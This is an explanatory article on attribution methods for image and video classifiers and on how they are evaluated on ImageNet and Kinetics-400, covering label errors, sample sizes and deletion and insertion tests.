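# ImageNet and Kinetics-400 as tests of explanation methods for vision models

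## Explanation methods, vision models and what a good explanation means

An explanation method for a vision model is a procedure for finding out what the model's prediction depended on. The most common kind, the attribution method, scores each pixel, patch or frame by how much it contributed to one prediction. The scores form a heatmap when laid over the input as colours. Developers use heatmaps to catch a classifier that has learned the wrong thing, such as the background instead of the object.

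Researchers test most of these methods on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Kinetics-400, a public collection of short clips of 400 human actions. They usually rank the methods from best to worst. A ranking may or may not hold for other types of model or image, for video whose meaning depends on motion, or for a person who has to act on the heatmap. Judging whether it holds requires knowing how the methods work and what "best" means in each test.

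### From a photograph to a heatmap

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball through an eight-layer network they had trained on ImageNet. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the crop. Each filter responds to one local pattern, and its responses form a grid, called a feature map, that keeps the layout of the photograph. The layer then sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU) and keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 values.

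Each of the next four layers does much the same to the output of the layer before it. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and the fifth to whole objects. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 numbers. Two further layers combine all 9,216 numbers, and their outputs no longer have a spatial layout. The last layer computes one number per class, the class score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

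Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's probability for "pomeranian" at each position. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability fell sharply and the network's top label changed to "tennis ball". Plotting these probabilities by position gives a heatmap. The procedure, now known as Occlusion, is one of the oldest attribution methods still in use.

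### Types of model

The network above is a convolutional network (CNN), an image model built from filters that each cover a small area of their input. A position in a late feature map therefore still corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph. ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers, is the usual reference model in tests of explanations.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. For every token, an attention layer computes a row of weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of all the tokens' contents. The standard version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and adds a "class token", from which it computes the class scores. Among newer designs, Swin restricts attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax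 in attention with a linear formula that takes less compute. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that neither has a class token, which some explanation methods need.

Video transformers extend the patches through time, so each token covers a small block of pixels over a few frames and attention can link blocks in different frames. Video Swin Transformer is a common example. A state-space video model, such as VideoMamba, processes the video patches in sequence and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Its computation grows linearly with clip length, while that of full attention grows quadratically. State-space models compute no attention weights, so explanation methods that need them cannot be applied.

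### Gradient methods

Attribution methods fall into four families, which differ in the part of the network they draw on. The gradient methods use the slope of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the simplest one for CNNs, the saliency map. For an image $x$ and the score $S$ of the chosen class, the attribution of pixel value $x_i$ is

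$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

and a colour pixel takes the largest of its three values. The reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows directly how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that function. One backward pass through the network is enough. In their related work on synthesising images for a class, Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score to the probability, because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

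A slope describes sensitivity at one point, which is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat from $x=1$ onwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the saliency method gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, normally a black image, to the real image:

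$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy network this comes to $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The method's weakness is the baseline. If it is black, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels score zero however much the model relies on them.

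Other gradient-based methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or take its variance over those copies (VarGrad). All methods in this family need access to the inside of the network, and any noise or flat stretches in its gradients carry over into their explanations.

### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for CNNs, stops at the last convolutional layer and never goes back to the pixels. That layer is the last place where the layout of the photograph survives, and its maps already respond to object parts. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$, uses the average as the weight of that map, and adds the weighted maps:

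$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a map, and the ReLU keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. The result is specific to a class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map highlights the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method, gave nearly identical pictures for the two classes.

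Grad-CAM's maps have low resolution. On the older CNN VGG-16 the map has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and on many newer models it has only 7 by 7. Grad-CAM also relies on each cell in the last map still corresponding to the same place in the photograph. This is roughly true in a CNN but doubtful in a transformer, where attention can move information between distant patches over many layers. In ViT-B/16, the scores also come from the class token alone, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient, and Nishankar and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM one step earlier in the network.

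### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. They need no access to the model's internals, so they are the easiest methods to apply to different architectures. The simplest is occlusion, which slides a grey square across the image. It can miss evidence that appears twice, because hiding one of two tennis balls may not change the output.

RISE hides many regions at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw small grids of random zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift them by a random amount, and multiply the photograph by each resulting mask $M_i$. The attribution of pixel $\lambda$ is then

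$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the class and $N$ the number of masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a simpler reading: leaving aside the smooth edges, a pixel's attribution is the model's average prediction over the masks that keep that pixel. The coarse grids are there for a reason. Masking pixels independently would allow $2^{H \times W}$ different masks for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, far too many to sample well, and tiny scattered changes can throw a classifier off in ways that have nothing to do with the content.

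LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random subsets of these, run the classifier on each altered picture $z$, and look for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which superpixels are present and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for pictures closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Anything that does not live in a superpixel is out of reach: Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where no presence or absence of a patch could explain the prediction.

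All these methods hide parts of the image, and a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may therefore drop because the picture is strange, not because the hidden part mattered. LIME and RISE also need to run the model many times per image. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network.

### Attention and relevance methods

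Transformers produce a table of attention weights in every layer, and it is tempting to treat those weights as the explanation. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced for language models, multiplies the tables together from the first layer to the last:

$$R_L = \tfrac12\,(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

$A_L$ is the attention table of layer $L$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which also carries each token through the layer unchanged. The class token's row in the final table gives one attribution per patch.

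Rollout uses only the attention weights. It ignores what the tokens contain and everything the other parts of each layer do to them, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact course of the network's hidden states. The formula also doesn't include the class, so for the Pomeranian photograph it would produce the same heatmap for "pomeranian" and "tennis ball".

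Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts at the class score and shares it out backwards. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

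where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. The total stays the same in every layer and equals the class score, a conservation rule that *What is relevant in a text document?* sets out. Unlike rollout, LRP uses every weight and activation, and it needs a separate rule for each type of layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combined LRP with gradients to get class-specific heatmaps from transformers, and a later variant, AttnLRP, added rules for the softmax and the products inside attention. Those rules cover standard attention only. Of the seven transformer-type models in their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues could apply rollout and AttnLRP to just one, ViT-B/16.

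Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a defect if an explanation is meant to describe a model's input-output behaviour. It may not be a defect for someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer, since the two networks compute it differently.

### Explaining by concepts

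A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, starts from this complaint in discussing methods based on concepts. The best known is TCAV, which Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random pictures, and records the network's internal activity for both. A flat boundary separates the two groups, and the direction at right angles to it represents "stripedness". If a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra", the prediction is sensitive to stripes. Fel's own method, CRAFT, extracts concepts from the network's activity automatically, so the user doesn't have to collect examples, and then estimates how much each concept matters. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite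 a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, have a similar aim.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. It misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, and the LIME explanation for that photograph highlighted the snow.

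That explanation has high faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the model used, but low plausibility, meaning that it differs from what people expect or look at. Anyone marking the evidence for "wolf" would mark the muzzle, ears and coat. A heatmap that highlighted the animal's face would look much better, but it would misrepresent what the model used.

An explanation's usefulness depends on the person using it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 named the snow as a likely cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. The implausible heatmap was useful here because it helped students notice the classifier's reliance on snow. However, the group was small, and the same students answered both times, so a second look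 at the photographs may account for part of the change.

A faithful heatmap can also be useless. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map covering a cat does not show why the model chose "tiger cat" over some other cat, because its grid is too coarse to show the stripes. They argue that a completely faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which nobody could understand. Fel reports that heatmaps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but helped little in complex ones.

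### The missing ground truth

The husky test works because the experimenters knew which cue the model used, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph. Annotators can record that a photograph shows a Pomeranian and draw a box around the dog, but this doesn't establish what a network used, since two networks may label the same photograph correctly from different cues. Saha and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400. In one "playing tennis" clip, the heatmap highlighted the moving rackets, while in another it highlighted the court but not the players. They list the second result among the method's limitations, but the heatmap could equally be correct if the model recognises tennis by the court. The clip alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

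Knowing a model's complete formula does not fully settle how much each pixel contributed to the output, because the answer also depends on how one defines contribution. Suppose the formula is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

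Sundararajan et al. (2017) found no empirical test they could think of that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from artefacts of the altered images. They therefore wrote down axioms that any attribution should satisfy and argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural method to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

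Other evaluations use a substitute for knowing what the model relied on. Some tests hide the high-scoring parts of an image and record how the prediction changes. Others measure localisation, the degree to which a heatmap falls on the labelled object, although Petsiuk and colleagues object that this penalises a heatmap for showing the road when the model used the road to recognise a car. A planted cue, like the snow, supplies a known answer but requires an artificial model. Selvaraju and colleagues used another attribution method, Occlusion, as the reference. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with Occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but the correlations measure only agreement with Occlusion, which was low for both methods.

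### Rank correlation

Rank correlation, in the form due to Charles Spearman, measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to the regions of two heatmaps. Its other use is to compare two rankings of methods, and there it becomes a measure of transfer, the holding of a result from one dataset, model or task on another. For $n$ methods without ties,

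$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. The ranks below are invented.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| RISE | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with model A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Only the top two methods swap places between models A and B, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For model C, the squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho = 0$.

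Four methods can be ranked in only 24 orders, though, and 4 of those have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a random order would reach 0.8 one time in six. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Swapping two adjacent methods that scored 0.81 and 0.80 lowers the correlation as much as swapping two that scored 0.9 and 0.2.

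## Why ImageNet and Kinetics-400 are used, and how much of them a test covers

Researchers built ImageNet and Kinetics-400 to train and compare classifiers. Both are now also used to test explanation methods, mainly because models trained on them are easy to get.

### ImageNet

In papers on explanation methods, "ImageNet" normally means a 1,000-class subset of a much larger collection. In August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images, sorted into 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues drew the subset for an annual object recognition contest, as they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The classes have not changed since 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. Dog breeds now make up 120 of the 1,000 classes.

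The subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The organisers keep the test labels secret, so papers generally use the validation set.

ImageNet's images came from Flickr and other search engines. The organisers searched for synonyms of each class in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each image contained the class. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for difficult classes such as Burmese cats. Workers also drew a box around every instance of the labelled class in all 50,000 validation images, which makes localisation tests possible. The objects tend to be large, filling 35.8% of the image in the average class.

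### Kinetics-400

In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) modelled Kinetics-400 on ImageNet. The standard video datasets, HMDB-51 and UCF-101, had 6,766 and 13,320 clips, too few to train the deep networks of the time. Kinetics-400 had 306,245 clips, each about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. Each of its 400 classes had 250 to 1,000 clips for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing.

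To find the clips, Kay and colleagues matched video titles against their list of actions. They then ran image classifiers over the individual frames and cut ten seconds around the frames with the highest scores. Workers watched each candidate clip without sound and answered whether they could see a person performing the action. A clip needed at least three "yes" answers, normally out of five, to be included. Because image classifiers chose the candidates from single frames, the dataset may favour actions that are recognisable from a still.

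### Reasons for using them

The strongest reason for using these datasets is that trained models are readily available. ImageNet results appear in virtually every recent paper on a vision architecture, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Nishankar and colleagues took all eight models in their benchmark from timm, a public library of trained image networks, so they didn't have to train any themselves, and others can check their results on exactly the same networks. Trained video models are also available. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attribution method of the same name for state-space video models and tests it on released VideoMamba models in three sizes.

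A familiar dataset also lets researchers compare their scores with older ones, but only if the other settings match. Nishankar and colleagues blame many of the conflicting results in the literature on inconsistent settings, such as what replaces a hidden region in a test.

Having many classes also helps. A model that has to separate 120 dog breeds must use finer evidence than one that only separates dogs from cars, so its explanations are harder to guess from the picture alone.

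Other groups keep adding annotations to ImageNet. ImageNet-S, for example, supplies masks that trace the object's outline pixel by pixel, a much stricter target than a box. Kinetics-400 has only one label per clip, with no boxes and no start or end times for the action, so Trędowicz and colleagues used two other datasets for localisation tests. Something-Something V2 has boxes around hands and objects, and COIN is a set of instructional videos with the start and end of each step marked.

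### Sample sizes

A test on ImageNet may use only a small part of the validation set. Nishankar and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 images, one fiftieth of the validation set, for their main comparison and far fewer for some follow-up checks. Trędowicz and colleagues used between 120 and 2,000 Kinetics-400 clips, depending on the test. The table gives shares of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and of the 19,881 Kinetics-400 validation clips available to Trędowicz and colleagues.

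| Test | Source | Sample | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of 13 attribution methods | Nishankar and colleagues | 1,000 images | 2.0% |
| Repeat of the stability test for two methods | Nishankar and colleagues | 100 images | 0.2% |
| Removal tests on variants of READ | Trędowicz and colleagues | 2,000 clips | 10.1% |
| Accuracy when the model sees only the top-scoring frames | Trędowicz and colleagues | 491–500 clips | 2.5% |
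| How often the first frame scores highest | Trędowicz and colleagues | 300 clips | 1.5% |
| Change in the heatmap for a different class | Trędowicz and colleagues | 200 clips | 1.0% |
| Change in the heatmap after randomising the model | Trędowicz and colleagues | 120 clips | 0.6% |

Using small samples weakens the case for choosing these datasets for their many classes. A sample of 1,000 ImageNet images has about one image per class, and 300 Kinetics-400 clips cannot include all 400 actions. An average over such a sample can be quite accurate but gives almost no information about any single class. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not break their results down by class, so the results would not show whether a method fails on, say, small or texture-less objects.

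### Run times

The main obstacle to using the full validation set is computing time, and the differences between methods are enormous. Nishankar and colleagues measured the average time per heatmap on a single graphics processor. Multiplying by 50,000 gives the time for the full validation set with one model:

| Method | Time per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 ms | 17 minutes |
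| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms | 22 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 s | 6.7 hours |
| RISE | 0.67 s | 9.3 hours |
| LIME | 1.49 s | 21 hours |
| Occlusion | 11.0 s | 153 hours |

Occlusion is slow because it reruns the model for every position of the grey square. The small differences among the fastest methods are not very reliable, because SmoothGrad was measured as faster than the plain saliency map (31.9 ms) even though it needs several gradients per image and the saliency map needs only one.

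Eleven of the thirteen methods run on all eight models. Producing one heatmap per image with each of them takes about 31 hours for the 1,000-image sample. The full validation set would take 64 days, four fifths of that for Occlusion.

Scoring the heatmaps requires more computation. The benchmark's stability test compares each heatmap with those of three slightly altered copies of the image, so it needs three more heatmaps for each one it scores. For one of the removal tests, Nishankar and colleagues cut the number of repetitions from the software's default of 100 to 20 to keep the work manageable.

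For video, scoring an explanation can take longer than producing it. In their removal tests, Trędowicz and colleagues both restore and remove 14 different fractions of a clip. They do this separately for whole frames, for patches within frames and for both together, which makes 84 altered versions of each clip. The largest VideoMamba model takes 37 ms to classify one clip, so classifying all 84 versions takes about 3.1 seconds, while READ produces the heatmap in 0.16 seconds.

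Some of the computing time is due to slow code. MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of model, took 19.8 seconds per clip with its released code. Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote it to use a faster routine and got numerically equivalent heatmaps in 0.18 seconds per clip. For the 19,881 validation clips, this cuts the total from about 110 hours to about one.

The amount of computation a method needs also affects whether it gets tested. Trędowicz and colleagues included RISE only in their example pictures for this reason. Nishankar and colleagues scored heatmaps against the exact object masks only for gradient and class activation methods, leaving out Occlusion, RISE and LIME. A method can therefore be missing from a ranking because it needed too much computation rather than because it did badly.

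### Sampling error

Whether 1,000 images are enough depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. Take a test that counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap lands inside the object's box. If the true hit rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a hit rate of 90% on 1,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000} = 0.0095$, or 0.95 percentage points. With all 50,000 images, it is 0.13 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured 90% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of roughly 88% to 92%.

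Comparisons between methods are often more precise than this, because all the methods explain the same images. Suppose that method A scores 90% and method B 92% on the same 1,000 images. With two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. But if the two methods disagree on only 40 images, with B alone hitting on 30 and A alone on 10, the standard error is 0.63 points, and the gap is more than three times as large. Readers can't calculate this smaller error if a paper reports only the two averages, because it depends on how many images the methods disagree on.

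So 1,000 images are enough to show large gaps between methods but too few to rank methods that are a point apart. Adding more images to a test on eight networks would not show how the methods perform on other networks.

For five of the eight models that Nishankar and colleagues tested (PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT), 53 of the 55 published hit rates are even hundredths, such as 0.62, 0.64 or 0.88. With 1,000 images, about half should be odd. A test on 50 images would give only even values, since each image would be worth two points, and the standard error of a 90% hit rate would be 4.2 points instead of 0.95. But two of the values are odd, and the paper reports 1,000 images for each of these comparisons, so the cause is unclear. Until someone checks the raw results, small differences on those five models deserve extra caution.

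### Wrong and multiple labels

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images, found 5 errors, and estimated that 99.7% of the labels were correct. Later studies found many more errors, partly because they used a different question. The original workers saw one proposed class and answered yes or no. Someone who is shown a feather boa and asked whether it is a "quill" may well say yes, but would choose "feather boa" if offered both names.

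Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation images and allowed more than one label per image. They collected candidate labels from six models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people then rated the candidates for each of the remaining 24,889 images. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images (6.3%) with no acceptable label. About 29% of the re-annotated images had either several objects or a class with a near-duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) similarly asked workers to choose a label for each distinct object in 10,000 validation images.

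The newest check of the ImageNet labels covers the whole validation set. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who worked with suggestions from several models. They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. A second round of checking was still under way when they published. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an overview of earlier work, gives an estimate of about 20% wrong labels in the validation set.

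These figures vary partly because people disagree about which objects to label. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but found that the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They settled on labeling objects that stand out at first glance.

Wrong labels don't affect many removal tests, because these track the class the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. Localisation tests, however, rely on the label. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. If a model correctly answered "suspension bridge" and its heatmap fell on the bridge, a test that expected a pier would score it as a miss. Images with several objects cause the same problem even when the label is right. Over 75% of the "desktop computer" images, for example, also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk.

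Such errors affect all the methods on the same images, so they may well leave the ranking of methods for one model unchanged. They are more likely to distort comparisons between models. If one model predicts "monitor" more often than another, its heatmaps will seem to miss the computer more often, even if they are just as faithful.

Beyer and colleagues found that a model that recognised everything in the "desktop computer" pictures and picked one correct label at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time, apparently because they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. A faithful heatmap for such a model might highlight whatever predicts that label, which need not be the object itself.

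The new annotation could partly fix this problem. Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around the prominent objects of every class, so a test could compare the heatmap with the object the model named. But they annotated only the validation set, and they warn that the models' suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

### Missing clips and a shuffled label list

Kinetics-400 has the multiple-label problem too. Kay and colleagues mention clips of people texting while driving, or brushing their teeth while dancing. Both actions in each example are classes in the dataset, but such a clip will probably have only one of the two labels.

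One problem specific to video is that clips can become unavailable. Kay and colleagues released Kinetics-400 as a list of YouTube links and time intervals, so a clip can no longer be downloaded once its owner deletes the video. The original dataset had an average of 766 clips per class and a minimum of 400. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that by October 2020 the average had fallen to 683 and the minimum to 303. This suggests a loss of roughly 11% in three years, with some classes losing a larger share than others.

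Trędowicz and colleagues could still use 19,881 of the 19,906 Kinetics-400 validation clips on their list. For COIN, 7,587 of the 10,526 videos on their download list were no longer available, which left 706 test clips. They warn that their COIN results are not directly comparable with results on the official test set. The same caution applies to comparing Kinetics-400 results from copies downloaded in different years, unless the papers list the clips they used.

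Trędowicz and colleagues also report that the 400 outputs of the released VideoMamba model for Kinetics-400 are not in the alphabetical order of the class list. If someone assumes they are, the model still runs without an error, but its measured accuracy is at chance, about one correct clip in 400. An explanation test that looks up the labelled class would then produce heatmaps for the wrong action and track the wrong probability, and the results could easily be mistaken for a failure of the explanation method. Trędowicz and colleagues avoided this by loading the correct order and checking the model's accuracy before they computed any heatmaps.

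## Tests that remove parts of the image

Removal tests hide or restore parts of a photograph in the order of their attribution scores. They are among the most widely used measures of faithfulness on ImageNet. If a heatmap highlights the pixels that the model relied on, hiding those pixels should quickly lower the model's confidence.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard versions together with RISE. Deletion starts with the full photograph and removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Insertion starts with an empty picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. For a photograph of $N$ pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores as

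$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the photograph without its top $k$ pixels, $I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ shows only those $k$ pixels, and $f$ is the probability of the class. Each score is the area under a curve of this probability. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and many papers report insertion minus deletion.

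Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a dog's face, its body, a ball and some grass. A classifier gives "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.90, and a heatmap ranks the patches in the order listed. The probabilities below are invented, and hidden patches are black.

| Step | Visible in deletion | Probability | Visible in insertion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | body, ball, grass | 0.40 | face | 0.60 |
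| 2 | ball, grass | 0.10 | face, body | 0.80 |
| 3 | grass | 0.10 | face, body, ball | 0.80 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00 | everything | 0.90 |

The deletion score is $(0.40+0.10+0.10+0.00)/4 = 0.15$ and the insertion score is $(0.60+0.80+0.80+0.90)/4 = 0.775$. A heatmap with the reverse order, grass first, would do much worse on both, with $(0.80+0.80+0.60+0.00)/4 = 0.55$ for deletion and $(0.10+0.10+0.40+0.90)/4 = 0.375$ for insertion.

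The two scores can also disagree, because deletion tests whether a heatmap finds the parts the model depends on, while insertion tests whether it finds parts that are enough by themselves. Suppose the body alone gets a probability of only 0.20, and the face, ball and grass without the body get 0.30, because the ball pulls the classifier towards "tennis ball". A heatmap that ranks the body above the face then scores 0.125 on deletion, slightly better than the 0.15 for one that ranks the face above the body, but 0.675 on insertion, clearly worse than 0.775.

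Deletion and insertion tests can rank explanation methods differently on real networks. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) tested eight methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score but the second-worst insertion score. RISE had the best insertion score and came sixth on deletion. The rank correlation between the two orderings, calculated from the published scores, is −0.62, so methods that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

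### The choice of fill

Tests that remove parts of an image must fill in the hidden pixels, commonly with black, the average colour of the dataset, or a blurred copy of the image.

In the toy example, blurring patches could change both scores even with the same heatmap and classifier. A blurred patch might still show the dog's colour and rough shape, so the fully blurred picture might get a probability of 0.20. The deletion probabilities could then be 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and the deletion score would rise from 0.15 to 0.375. With insertion probabilities of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, the insertion score would rise from 0.775 to about 0.84.

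Schinagl and colleagues published scores for all three fills, using ViT-B/16 and all 50,000 validation images. The TIS method in the table removes sets of patch tokens from a transformer's input.

| Method | Deletion: black | Deletion: mean colour | Deletion: blur | Insertion: black | Insertion: mean colour | Insertion: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.550 |
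| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.614 |
| TIS | 0.121 | 0.133 | 0.173 | 0.598 | 0.628 | 0.688 |

Changing the fill from black to blur changed the deletion score of Integrated Gradients by 0.07, twice the gap between Integrated Gradients and TIS with a black fill. Scores from papers that used different fills are therefore not comparable. However, ranking all ten entries in the full comparison by insertion minus deletion gives the same order for black, mean colour and blur.

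### Pictures with holes

The main objection to these tests, which also applies to perturbation methods, is that the probability may drop because a picture with holes is unlike the model's training images, not because the hidden pixels mattered. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out that the filled areas create sharp contrasts that the model was not trained to process.

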